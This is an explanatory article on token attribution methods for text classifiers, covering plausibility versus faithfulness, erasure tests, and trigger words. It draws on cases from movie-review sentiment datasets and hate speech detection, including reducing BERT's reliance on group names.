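# Can token attribution be trusted when a few trigger words solve the task?

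## Token attribution, plausibility and faithfulness

Token attribution is a way to explain a text classifier's or language model's output for a particular text. It scores each token (a word or part of a word) by how much it contributed to that output. Software usually displays the scores as a heat map, with heavier shading for higher scores. Developers use these maps to find out why a classifier went wrong, or whether it was right for a bad reason. The scores are harder to check than to produce, because nobody knows beforehand which words a neural network relied on.

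Most readers will take the sentence "Great movie for a great nap!" as a complaint. In *ferret*, Attanasio, Pastor and colleagues (2022) ran it through a sentiment classifier based on the multilingual language model XLM-RoBERTa, which gave the label Positive a probability of 0.92. They then used their software library, also called ferret, to compute token attribution scores for that label by several methods. Positive scores count towards the label and negative ones against it.

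| Token | SHAP | LIME | Gradient | Gradient times input | Integrated gradients (times input) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great | 0.35 | −0.07 | 0.12 | −0.11 | −0.09 |
| movie | 0.12 | −0.08 | 0.17 | −0.09 | −0.15 |
| for | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.06 | −0.08 | −0.17 |
| a | 0.06 | −0.01 | 0.04 | 0.03 | −0.15 |
| great | 0.35 | −0.24 | 0.14 | 0.03 | −0.10 |
| nap | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.11 | −0.24 |
| ! | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.05 | −0.05 | −0.10 |

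The SHAP column attributes the label mainly to the two occurrences of "great". In the LIME column, both count against the label and "nap" counts in favour, which is nearly the opposite explanation of the same prediction. Attanasio and colleagues think the SHAP column is right and that the classifier leans Positive when "great" appears, whatever the context. If they are right, "great" is a trigger word, meaning that its presence is enough to predict the label.

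Attribution methods often disagree in this way. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) shows a film-review snippet in which one method ranks the token "eastwood" highest and two others rank it lowest. A developer who suspected the model of attaching sentiment to actors' names could not tell from these rankings whether it did.

### How the methods compute a score

A classifier first turns token *i* into a vector of numbers $x_i$, its embedding. The classifier's score for class *c* on the whole text is $f_c(x)$, and the attribution of token *i* is $s_i$.

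Gradient methods measure how fast $f_c$ would change if $x_i$ moved slightly. The gradient has one entry per dimension of the embedding, and a norm boils these down to a single number:

$$s_i = \lVert \nabla_{x_i} f_c(x) \rVert_2$$

A score based on a norm is never negative, so it cannot show which words counted against the label. Gradient times input keeps the sign by taking a dot product, $s_i = \nabla_{x_i} f_c(x) \cdot x_i$. For a linear model, this is coefficient times value, the quantity a statistician would look at.

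Either score can be zero for an input that matters. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a one-variable case: a function that climbs from 0 to 1 as *x* goes from 0 to 1, and stays flat after that. At *x* = 2 the gradient is zero, although the output owes its whole value to *x*. Their remedy, integrated gradients, averages the gradient along a straight path from a neutral baseline *b* to the actual input. For text, with *m* steps along the path, this becomes

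$$s_i = (x_i - b_i) \cdot \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_{x_i} f_c\!\left(b + \tfrac{k}{m}(x-b)\right)$$

In the one-variable case, with the baseline at 0, half of the path has slope 1 and half has slope 0, so the score is 2 × ½ = 1, the full change in output. In general, with enough steps, the scores add up to $f_c(x) - f_c(b)$, a property called completeness. The user still has to choose the baseline, and text has no obvious blank input. Zero vectors and mask tokens are both used.

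LIME needs no gradients. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proposed fitting a simple, readable model to the complicated one in the neighbourhood of a single prediction. For text, the procedure makes many copies of the input with random words missing, runs the classifier on each copy, and fits a linear model *g* that predicts the classifier's output from which words are present. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, write the fit as minimising

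$$\sum_z \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(x_z) - g(z)\bigr)^2 + \Omega(g)$$

where *z* records which words survive in the copy $x_z$, $\pi_x$ gives more weight to copies that resemble the original, and $\Omega$ penalises complicated fits. The coefficients of *g* are the scores.

SHAP borrows the Shapley value, a 1953 rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. Here the players are tokens. One adds them to the text in some order, notes how much the output moves when token *i* arrives, and averages over all possible orders. With $v(S)$ for the model's output when only the tokens in *S* are present, and *d* tokens in all,

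$$s_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

An exact answer for $d$ tokens takes $2^d$ evaluations. That is 128 for the seven tokens of the nap sentence, but it is generally infeasible beyond about twenty tokens, so practical versions approximate the answer.

The simplest method, leave-one-out, deletes one token and records the drop in the model's output, $s_i = f_c(x) - f_c(x \setminus i)$. This corresponds to the single term of the Shapley sum in which every other token is present, so it can miss the importance of redundant tokens. If "great" occurs twice in a sentence, deleting either one may change the output little because the other remains.

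Finally, attention weights can serve as token scores without extra computation, because the model already produces them. A transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, repeatedly replaces each token's vector with a weighted mixture of the vectors around it. *Disagreeing Rationales* (Muscato, Chen and colleagues, 2026) scores each token by the weight it receives from a summary marker at the start of the text, or by the average weight it receives from all positions. Researchers have long disputed whether such weights explain a prediction at all, and a later section returns to this question.

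Two of these methods can disagree even when neither is mistaken. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the function min(x₁, x₂) with inputs 1 and 3 and a baseline of zero. Integrated gradients attributes the whole output to x₁, because x₁ is the smaller value all along the path from the baseline to the input. The Shapley calculation attributes half to each input. The researchers call a preference between the two answers somewhat subjective.

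### Plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish plausibility from faithfulness, which earlier work on natural-language processing (NLP) often conflated. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process that produced the model's output.

Researchers usually measure plausibility against human rationales, the words that annotators marked as the reason for a label. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, assembled seven datasets with such markings and a standard set of measures. Let *R* be the set of tokens an annotator marked and $\hat R$ the set an explanation picks out. Intersection over union (IoU) is

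$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|\hat R \cap R|}{|\hat R \cup R|}$$

and token F1 combines precision *P*, the share of picked tokens that the annotator also marked, with recall *Q*, the share of marked tokens that the explanation also picked:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PQ}{P+Q}$$

Attribution methods return scores rather than sets of tokens, so DeYoung and colleagues keep the top *k* tokens, where *k* is the average length of a human rationale in the dataset. They also report the area under the precision–recall curve (AUPRC), which needs no cut-off and is high when the tokens humans marked rank above the unmarked ones.

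Suppose an annotator reads the nap sentence as negative and marks "great nap", and let *k* be 2. SHAP's top tokens are the two occurrences of "great". One of them is in the annotator's pair, so the intersection has one token and the union has three. IoU is therefore 1/3, and precision, recall and F1 are all 1/2. The gradient norm's top tokens are "nap" and "movie", and LIME's are "nap" and the exclamation mark. Each pair also shares one token with the annotator's, so the scores are the same. The three methods tie even though they give incompatible accounts of the prediction. IoU and F1 can't break each other's ties, because on a single text F1 always equals 2·IoU/(1 + IoU).

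If an annotator misses the joke, calls the sentence positive and marks both occurrences of "great", SHAP scores a perfect 1 on both measures and the other two methods score 0, even though the classifier is the same.

### Faithfulness and the erasure tests

The usual tests of faithfulness leave the annotator out. An erasure test removes the top-scored tokens, or keeps only those, and measures what happens to the output. DeYoung and colleagues define two such scores, where *m(x)* is the probability the model gives to the class it originally predicted and *r* is the set of top-scored tokens:

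$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x) - m(x \setminus r)$$

$$\text{sufficiency} = m(x) - m(r)$$

A good attribution has high comprehensiveness, meaning that the model loses confidence without these tokens, and low sufficiency, meaning that these tokens alone nearly reproduce the prediction. Researchers commonly average over several values of *k* to avoid depending on one. ERASER uses the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent of tokens, while ferret discards tokens with negative scores and then uses the top 10 to 100 per cent in steps of ten.

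On the nap sentence, the three methods that tied for plausibility differ in faithfulness. SHAP has a comprehensiveness of 0.41 and a sufficiency of 0.09, compared with 0.34 and 0.21 for the gradient norm and 0.01 and 0.53 for LIME. These scores support the reading that "great" drove the label, but the comparison is a little uneven. The gradient norm has no negative scores, so at the top of the range the entire sentence is deleted, which is bound to produce a drop. LIME gives only three tokens positive scores, so at most three can be deleted.

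Plausibility and faithfulness scores can also disagree on real datasets. In ERASER's MultiRC dataset, which has reading-comprehension questions whose answers depend on several sentences, attention matched the human rationales better than LIME did (AUPRC of 0.244 against 0.208). But attention barely beat randomly assigned scores on the erasure test, with a comprehensiveness of 0.036 against 0.029, while LIME reached 0.213. On the benchmark's fact-checking and sentence-inference datasets, however, LIME beat attention on both measures.

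Erasure tests can also mislead, because text with words missing is not normal text, and a model may lose confidence simply because it has never seen anything like it. Sundararajan and colleagues gave up on empirical tests of attribution for roughly this reason and argued from axioms instead. They could not devise a test that distinguished between artefacts of the altered input, faults in the model and faults in the attribution method.

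The measures can also contradict each other. In ferret's output, the scores from integrated gradients (times input) are all negative and its comprehensiveness is 0.00, yet it has the highest rank correlation with leave-one-out scores of any method, 0.52 compared with 0.43 for SHAP. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) proves that comprehensiveness and sufficiency can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. The paper's construction, rescaled to probabilities, has four features, which can be read as words, and a model that gives the full text a score of 1.

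| Explanation | Score with only these words | Sufficiency (low is better) | Score without these words | Comprehensiveness (high is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words 2 and 3 | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Words 3 and 4 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.95 |

Sufficiency favours words 2 and 3, while comprehensiveness favours words 3 and 4. Shanklin and colleagues do not conclude that one measure is wrong. A highlighted phrase can mean "the model needed these words" or "these words were enough", and asking only for accuracy does not specify which claim is being tested. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) makes part of that choice explicit. It defines an attribution as faithful only relative to a named model, a stated family of interventions and a tolerance, and the attribution's scores must predict the effects of those interventions to within that tolerance.

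### Why human judgement cannot settle faithfulness

Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate the practical risk with a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and assumes the explanation describes the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case here, because the judge would find it convincing.

Their first guideline for testing faithfulness is to state which property is being tested. The second is that human raters should not judge the quality of an explanation, because they do not know how the model works; if they did, they would not need the explanation. Such ratings measure plausibility. The third rules out human-provided gold labels, because an explanation has to account for a model's errors as well as its successes, and gold labels reflect what people think the model *should* have done. In the nap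 sentence, for example, the annotator who marks "great nap" is justifying Negative, but the model answered Positive, so a method that matched this annotator perfectly would be explaining a decision the model did not make.

Under the remaining guidelines, a model that its designers call inherently interpretable has to pass the same tests as any other, and better performance by users who see the explanations does not show that the explanations are faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate the second point with a fictional system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the model when content words are highlighted and would make better decisions, even though every heat-map was unfaithful.

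Some researchers still use human ratings to assess faithfulness. Alongside their erasure tests, Muscato and colleagues asked five annotators to rate the faithfulness of highlights on forty social-media posts from 1 to 5. The annotators were to consider whether the highlights reflected what likely influenced the model, and whether removing them would likely change the prediction. They saw the post, the predicted label and the highlights, so they could only guess how removal would affect the prediction. Running the model without the highlighted words would have shown the effect directly.

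Jacovi and Goldberg also identify three assumptions behind the existing tests, without endorsing any of them. The model assumption is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning. Under this assumption, a method that explains two such models differently is unfaithful. The prediction assumption is that a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar, so explanations should not change much between near-identical inputs. This is awkward to test on text, because a word can't be changed by a tiny amount. The linearity assumption, which underlies heat-maps and erasure tests, is that some parts of the input matter more than others and that their contributions are independent.

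Language often breaks the linearity assumption. The nap sentence is a complaint because "great" appears together with "nap", and separate token scores can't record that combination. Sarpong and Commey's smallest example is the function x₁·x₂ with both inputs at 1. Integrated gradients gives each input half the credit when the baseline is (0, 0), but gives x₂ all the credit when the baseline is (1, 0). Both attributions are correct relative to their baselines, but neither shows that the output needs both inputs at once.

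The model assumption also has a drawback. Sundararajan and colleagues built a version of it into integrated gradients as an axiom. Two networks that give the same output on every input must receive the same attributions, even if they compute it differently. This is a sensible rule for assigning credit to words, but it means that even flawless attributions cannot be used to distinguish between two mechanisms that produce the same behaviour.

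Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that strict faithfulness is probably unattainable and propose that researchers measure degrees of faithfulness instead, by task among other things. The kind of task certainly matters. In a trigger task, which a model can solve almost entirely by spotting trigger words, a single word largely determines the model's output, so the linearity assumption is nearly true. Annotators are likely to mark that same word, whatever the model did. The eight cases that follow, from movie reviews to rule learning in large language models, bear on whether agreement with people shows that an attribution is correct, and on how much a correct attribution teaches us about the model's reasoning.

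## Movie reviews and the words people highlight

Sentiment classification means deciding whether a text expresses a positive or negative opinion. Researchers often test attribution methods on this task using movie reviews, and three English datasets are common. SST-2, from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, consists of sentences and snippets of about 19 words. IMDB contains full reviews by users of the IMDB film website. The movie-review set in the ERASER benchmark has 2,000 full reviews averaging 774 tokens.

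The movie reviews in ERASER come with human rationales, which are phrases that annotators marked as evidence. According to *Do Human Rationales Improve Machine Explanations?* (2019), half of the reviews are positive, 1,800 reviews have marked evidence, and about 8 of the 32 sentences in a typical review contain some. In *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020) found that the marked phrases cover 11.3 per cent of the words, compared with 34.6 per cent in their rationales for SST. The original annotators did not have to mark all the evidence, so DeYoung and colleagues hired new annotators to mark all of it in part of the data. On 96 reviews, individual annotators agreed with the majority vote at a Cohen's kappa of 0.71, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

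Most of these reviews are easy to classify. In "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie", any one of the three adjectives shows that the review is positive. Brandl and Eberle (2024) point out in *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification* that reviewers write to express a feeling and justify a rating, so their sentences usually contain clear keywords that both people and models can find. The four language models they tested, with 7 to 12 billion parameters, all scored at least 0.98 on English SST sentences without training for the task.

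### A keyword list as an explanation

A keyword-list baseline highlights any word in a review that appears on a fixed list of sentiment words, without ever running the classifier. In the example above, an annotator would probably mark "gorgeous", "witty" and "seductive", and the list would mark the same three words and get a perfect F1. Its F1 would be the same whether the classifier used those adjectives, answered Positive to every review, or had never been trained.

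Such lists are easy to find. *ER-Test* (2022) merges two published sentiment lexicons into one of about 170,000 words and phrases, and uses it in training in place of rationales marked in each review. The lexicon matches at least one word or phrase in 93 per cent of the SST training examples. With so many entries, some matches are probably weak, so this figure measures the lexicon's coverage rather than how well it would agree with annotators. *Extractive Adversarial Networks* (2018) includes a closer precedent, on personal attacks in online comments. One of its baselines scores the word weights of a bag-of-words classifier, which ignores word order, against human highlights.

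If a list can match people, then a match is weak evidence that an attribution method is faithful. Some illustrative numbers make this concrete. Let a method start with a 50 per cent chance of being faithful, and suppose a faithful method has a 0.9 probability of agreeing closely with human rationales. If an unfaithful method has a 0.85 probability of doing the same, then after a good result

$$P(\text{faithful} \mid \text{high agreement}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.9}{0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.85} \approx 0.51$$

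On a task where unfaithful methods rarely match people, the same result would be far more informative.

| | Unfaithful methods usually match people | Unfaithful methods rarely match people |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of high agreement if faithful | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Probability of high agreement if unfaithful | 0.85 | 0.1 |
| Chance the method is faithful after high agreement | 51% | 90% |
| Chance the method is faithful after low agreement | 40% | 10% |

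Getting from 50 to 90 per cent would take 39 independent results of the weaker kind. Results from more sentiment datasets would not be independent, because a list that matches annotators on SST-2 will probably match them on IMDB too.

The 0.85 is an assumption, and for many real methods it is too high. On SST-2, *Learning to Explain* (2026) reports token F1 against human rationales of only 0.287 for integrated gradients and 0.350 for the best of thirteen existing methods. The paper's own method scores highest, at 0.398, but it learns from human rationales how to turn a model's attention patterns into highlights. Such training is a good way to raise agreement with people, but the gain isn't evidence that the highlights have become more faithful. A developer can roughly estimate the missing probability by scoring a keyword list on the same reviews. If the list matches the human rationales as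 well as the attribution method does, the method's agreement with people is no reason to trust it.

Agreement also seems to depend heavily on how many keywords a task offers. Brandl and Eberle asked language models to classify a text and then pick out the words that supported their answer. On English movie snippets, kappa between these words and the words people highlighted was mostly between 0.4 and 0.6. With the same models on news articles about forced labour, it was 0.12 to 0.17 for "abuse of vulnerability", a category with few distinctive words, and 0.27 to 0.41 for physical and sexual violence, which has more of them.

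### A true attribution that looks wrong

Low agreement can also mislead. In *Why is "Problems" Predictive of Positive Sentiment?*, Qu, Arguello and Wang (2024) trained sentiment classifiers on 200,000 Amazon reviews from each of five product categories. They used logistic regression, which gives every word a fixed weight and adds the weights up, so there is no doubt about what each word contributes. In these classifiers, "problems" counts towards a positive review and "fit" towards a negative one.

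Both weights make sense given how people write reviews. Satisfied customers write "no more problems" and "without any problems". People mention fit mainly when a product did not fit, because they expect it to. The weights are not accidents of the training data, since all the classifiers reached an F1 of at least 0.90 on new reviews, and the researchers used only words whose removal made the classifier significantly worse.

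The study had 300 participants, 50 in each of six groups. Those who saw only the word guessed its sentiment correctly half the time, no better than chance. Only a quarter both guessed correctly and agreed that an AI system should treat the word as strong evidence. A pie chart showing how often the word occurred in positive and negative reviews improved the guesses, but participants found the chart understandable and trustworthy only when they also saw example reviews or common phrases. The results show that an annotator may reject an accurate attribution, but not how often this would happen with typical words, because Qu and colleagues deliberately chose counterintuitive ones.

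The explanation that satisfied people also does not quite explain the classifier. Logistic regression on single words cannot recognize "no more problems" as a phrase, because it adds the same weight for "problems" wherever the word appears, including in "problems with the battery". The phrase reflects how customers write, which explains why training produced that weight.

### Two models with the same highlights

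Even an accurate highlight doesn't show what the model does with the words. For example, two invented classifiers use the same word scores: "gorgeous" is +2, "witty" is +1, "bad" is −2 and every other word is zero. Model A adds the scores. Model B also adds them, but reverses the sign of the score for a word immediately after "not". Both answer Positive when the total is above zero.

Both models score "a gorgeous, witty film" at +3. Deleting "gorgeous" lowers each score by 2, and deleting "witty" lowers it by 1. The models give the same output for every selection of words from this sentence, so leave-one-out, SHAP and any other method that works by removing words must give both models the same attributions. The same is true of every review without a "not", so even a test set with thousands of such reviews could not tell the models apart. They differ on "not bad", which Model A scores at −2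 and Model B at +2.

| Word | Model A, leave-one-out | Model A, Shapley value | Model B, leave-one-out | Model B, Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| not | 0 | 0 | +4 | +2 |
| bad | −2 | −2 | +2 | 0 |

The scores now differ, so the phrase reveals that the models are different, but it doesn't reveal Model B's rule. Model B gives "not" alone a total of zero and needs both words to answer Positive. Its Shapley values, however, give "not" all the credit and "bad" none, so a reader might conclude that the model treats "not" as a positive word. Finding the rule would require trying other inputs, such as "not gorgeous", to see whether the sign flips.

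Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, discuss a long negative IMDB review that contains the phrase "very little positive". Their attribution method, which combines gradients and attention, ranks the whole phrase near the top, while other methods tend to pick out "positive" or words near it. They count this in favour of their method because "positive" is misleading without the words before it. That is true for a reader, but the example doesn't test whether the model read the phrase as a unit, for instance by changing "little" to "much".

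### Comparing highlights with random words

The erasure tests described earlier bypass the annotators, but a raw erasure score is hard to interpret. If a model keeps most of its confidence when it sees only the highlighted words, it might have done the same with any other handful of words. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, deal with this by comparing each explanation with random selections of the same size. They keep the top 20 per cent of tokens and calculate how much of the prediction survives, where *s* is the model's score for its answer:

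$$\text{retention} = \frac{s(\text{highlighted words only}) - s(\text{empty text})}{s(\text{full text}) - s(\text{empty text})}$$

Then they do the same for 50 random sets of tokens. An explanation's win rate is the share of random sets it beats, and random highlights should average about 50 per cent. In their worked example, a model gives "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" a score of 0.78, the words "gorgeous" and "seductive" alone 0.72, and an empty text 0.50. Retention is (0.72 − 0.50)/(0.78 − 0.50), or 79 per cent. If the explanation beats 46 of the 50 random sets, its win rate is 92 per cent.

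The experiments cover seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters and two attribution methods, attention and gradients. The English datasets are SST-2, IMDB, a news-topic dataset and e-SNLI, in which the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or neither. This gives 56 combinations of model, method and dataset. When the researchers deleted tokens, the win rate was below 50 per cent in 18 of the 56. Fourteen of these involved gradients, and half were on the two movie-review datasets. Nine of the 18 win rates are within five points of 50, though, so "worse than random" is too strong for some of them. The clear failures include several SST-2 sentences for which the gradient method ranked "a" first, ignored adjectives such as "gorgeous" and lost to every random set.

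The result can also depend on how one removes words. Besides deleting the unwanted tokens, Basu and Chakraborty tried replacing them with text from other examples, after filtering out words that obviously indicate a label. The replaced text looks more like normal language, but it may contain sentiment of its own. The win rates below are all for attention.

| Model and dataset | Deletion | Replacement |
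|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 on e-SNLI | 86.4% | 42.6% |
| Llama 3.2 on IMDB | 71.3% | 91.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 on SST-2 | 68.4% | 59.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 on e-SNLI | 77.3% | 77.5% |

Llama 3.2's attention scores on e-SNLI look highly faithful under one procedure and worse than random under the other. On IMDB the gap reverses, probably because deleting four-fifths of a long review leaves little that resembles a review. The researchers recommend reporting both numbers and treating the difference as uncertainty. Results also varied with the wording of the prompt, with GPT-2's attention win rate on SST-2 ranging from 43 to 73 per cent across five prompts.

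Huang and Chan found a related fault in "soft" erasure tests, which hide each word with a probability that depends on its score. A method that gives generally higher scores leaves more of the text visible. On IMDB, random scores left 80 words visible on average, while several gradient methods left about 20, so the comparison was unfair. After they adjusted every method to keep the same share of words, results on SST-2 were mixed. Random scores came last on the sufficiency measure for both models tested, but on comprehensiveness they beat seven of eight attribution methods with Llama and all eight with Mistral.

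Basu and Chakraborty also tested whether explanations that match human rationales are more faithful. For three models, they measured the correlation between an explanation's win rate and its overlap (IoU) with the human rationale. All the correlations were below 0.04 in absolute value, and they conclude that plausibility and faithfulness are independent.

That conclusion is stronger than the data allow, because the researchers only failed to detect a link. With about 400 examples per model, a correlation has to reach roughly 0.1 before a standard test can detect it, and noise in the individual win rates would also push the correlation towards zero. The comparison used e-SNLI and not movie reviews, so it can't settle the matter for sentiment, where trigger words are more common. One of the three models, GPT-2, got only 31 to 34 per cent of e-SNLI examples right in a separate trial of three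 prompts, which is no better than guessing among the three labels, so there is little reason to expect it to rely on the words people mark.

### Methods with habits of their own

The gradient method's tendency to highlight the word "a" may come from the method rather than the model. Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, tested for such biases using data with nothing to learn. They built sequences of 20 tokens, for example random strings of full stops and commas, gave them random labels, and trained two text classifiers, BERT and the newer ModernBERT, ten times each. The models did no better than chance. Since no position or token carried information about the label, an unbiased method should have given its top score to each of the 20 positions about equally often.

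Bias was measured as the Jensen–Shannon distance between the actual spread of top scores and an even one, from 0 for no bias to 1 for the maximum. With ModernBERT on the strings of full stops and commas, the plain gradient had a position bias of 0.66, strongly favouring the start of the text, while LIME's was 0.07. Integrated gradients were more even across positions but scored full stops higher than commas. Some of this bias could come from the trained models, because a network trained on noise may still react more to some positions than others. But the methods gave different results for the same model, so at least some of the bias must come from the methods.

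Kamp and colleagues then tested the classifiers on natural language, using the task of recognising statements about cause and effect. Each input had three sentences of the same kind, and the researchers used all six orderings, so no position was more informative than another. Both classifiers were now almost always right, but BERT's attributions still leaned slightly towards the last sentence. In most of the comparisons across both experiments, the method that differed most from the others was also the most biased, which gives some reason to distrust an outlier. Erasure tests did not identify the biased methods. In the random-label experiment, sufficiency and comprehensiveness were close to zero for every method, including the heavily biased plain gradient.

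An attribution method's bias towards certain tokens can make it look bad or good on movie reviews. Many snippets begin with "a" or "the", so a method that tends to score the first token highly will look absurd. A method biased towards adjectives would look excellent because people often highlight adjectives too, and its agreement with human rationales would not reveal that it scores them highly regardless of which words the model used.

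### Redundant trigger words

Erasure tests are particularly unreliable for reviews that contain several trigger words. Suppose a classifier gives Positive a probability of 1 if the review contains "gorgeous" or "seductive", and 0 otherwise. "A gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" contains both, so erasing either word alone leaves the probability at 1.

| Highlighted words | Comprehensiveness (high is better) | Sufficiency (low is better) |
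|---|---|---|
| gorgeous | 0 | 0 |
| gorgeous, seductive | 1 | 0 |
| a | 0 | 1 |

Deleting "gorgeous" changes nothing, because "seductive" remains. The highlight therefore gets the worst possible comprehensiveness, the same as a highlight on "a", although "gorgeous" is one of only two words the model responds to. Sufficiency distinguishes the two highlights. Leave-one-out would also score every word in this sentence zero, while the Shapley value would split the credit equally between the two triggers. Deleting more words at once helps only if the highlight includes every trigger, and a 774-token review may have dozens.

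Carton and colleagues found the same thing in real data. One Wikipedia comment contained two insults, but the annotator had marked only one. The marked insult alone was enough to preserve the model's prediction, yet deleting it lowered the model's probability by only 0.001 because the other insult remained.

To see how common this is, they took human rationales from six datasets, dropped a growing share of the marked words at random, and recalculated sufficiency and comprehensiveness at each step. If several words in a rationale would each suffice, the remaining ones still support the prediction, so sufficiency worsens slowly. Comprehensiveness falls fast because each dropped word joins the text outside the rationale, where it can support the prediction by itself. The ERASER movie reviews, SST and the Wikipedia comments all showed this pattern, the movie reviews most clearly. In e-SNLI and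 in MultiRC, the reading-comprehension dataset, sufficiency worsened quickly and comprehensiveness mostly fell slowly, which suggests that the marked words depend on one another.

The scores also vary with the classifier. In five of the six datasets, the same human rationales scored lower on sufficiency with RoBERTa, the most accurate model in the study, than with logistic regression or a random forest. They scored higher on comprehensiveness with RoBERTa, and very low with the simpler models. A low score can therefore mean that the annotator missed something, that the model uses different evidence, or that the text has more triggers than the highlight covers. Carton and colleagues recommend against comparing raw scores across models and suggest rescaling them by how much the prediction changes when all the text is removed.

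### What plausible highlights are good for

Plausibility still matters for other purposes. A highlight can point a reader to the key sentence, help an annotator decide on a label, or suggest a hypothesis to test. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) accepts all of these uses for the explanations that language models write, and objects only when people treat such an explanation as the source of the decision. The same distinction works well for heat maps.

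*Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* (2020) proposes a system in which one model selects a snippet and a second model classifies the text from that snippet alone. Nothing outside the snippet can influence the second model, so the natural thing left to measure is plausibility, or whether the snippet makes sense to people. The paper's user study replaces the second model with a person and checks whether that person can predict the right label. The design does not explain why the first model chose the snippet.

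In *UNIREX* (2021), annotators guessed which label the model had given from highlighted SST reviews. They guessed slightly more accurately with highlights from the paper's best method than with human rationales. But they felt most confident with highlights from a different method, so which highlights count as most convincing to people can depend on whether you measure accuracy or confidence.

Human rationales can also improve a classifier. Carton and colleagues found that RoBERTa classified the ERASER movie reviews more accurately when given only the words people had marked than when given the full text. There was no such benefit on SST, perhaps because a 19-word snippet has little to leave out. DeYoung and colleagues cite earlier work which found that asking annotators to justify their labels adds little effort for some tasks.

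Plausibility scores can depend on the instructions given to annotators. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP*, paid workers on Amazon's crowdsourcing platform to mark important words in 100 SST-2 reviews. Some workers with good records marked only the first word or a random scattering of punctuation. Carefully selected workers marked fewer words, and fewer function words, when asked to mark words whose removal would make them less confident of the sentiment than when asked to mark words that supported the sentiment. The plausibility scores of some attribution methods changed with the instructions, even though the methods' output was the same.

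## Hate speech and the single offensive word

In hate speech detection, the likely trigger words are slurs, insults and the names of groups that are often attacked. A classifier that reacts to such words one at a time can do more harm here than in film reviews. It may block a Muslim writer's post for containing the word "Muslim", or let through an attack that avoids obvious insults.

Mathew, Saha and colleagues (2020) built *HateXplain*, the first hate speech dataset that pairs labels with highlighted words. They used word lists to gather 20,148 posts from Twitter and from Gab, a social network with a high rate of hate speech. Three crowdworkers labelled each post hateful, offensive or normal and named the group it targeted. If the majority chose hateful or offensive, two or three annotators highlighted the words that justified the label. They marked about 5.5 tokens per post, and the average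 post has 23. Normal posts have no highlights.

A few words dominate these highlights. The three content words most often highlighted in hateful posts are two slurs and an old spelling of "Muslims", and they appear in 30 per cent of those posts. For offensive posts, the top three are two insults and the word "white", which appear in 47 per cent. A keyword list should therefore match the annotators' highlights fairly well, as it can on film reviews.

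The words do not predict the label as reliably, though. The normal posts were collected using the same word lists, and BERT gets only 69 per cent of the three-way labels right. In one antisemitic post that endorses genocide, LIME's highlights for BERT include several of the words the annotators marked, yet BERT labelled the post offensive rather than hateful.

### Finding a bias and reducing it

Group names become trigger words because of how researchers collect the data. Hate speech is rare in ordinary text, so they search by keyword or sample from forums that have a lot of it. In such a sample, "Muslim" appears mostly in hostile posts, so a classifier can learn to treat the name itself as hostile. *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation* (Kennedy, Jin and colleagues, 2020) provides the best evidence that attribution can help with this.

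They trained classifiers on 24,353 Gab posts, of which 2,027 were hateful. From the most heavily weighted words of a logistic regression they collected 25 group names. They then fine-tuned BERT and checked whether it relied on the same names, using a method called sampling and occlusion. The method masks a word and records how far the model's hate score *s* falls. It repeats this with different neighbouring words, supplied by a language model, and averages the results, so that the score depends less on one particular context:

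$$\phi(w) = \mathbb{E}\,[\,s(x) - s(x \setminus w)\,]$$

"Jews", "islam" and "muslim" were among BERT's twenty most important words. If this ranking was correct, BERT should also flag harmless text that mentions these groups. The researchers tested this on 12,500 New York Times articles that contained the names and presumably had no hate speech outside quotations. BERT flagged 22 per cent of them, including one that said many Africans feel most threatened by ethnic hatred of "black against black".

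Kennedy and colleagues then retrained BERT with a penalty on the importance of the group names, where $\mathcal{L}'$ is the ordinary classification loss, *S* the list of names and α the strength of the penalty:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}' + \alpha \sum_{w \in x \cap S} \phi(w)^2$$

| Version of BERT | F1 on Gab test posts | False alarms on New York Times articles |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 67.9 | 22.2% |
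| Group names deleted from all text | 63.4 | 10.2% |
| Penalty, α = 0.1 | 69.5 | 16.8% |
| Penalty, α = 1.0 | 66.7 | 9.9% |

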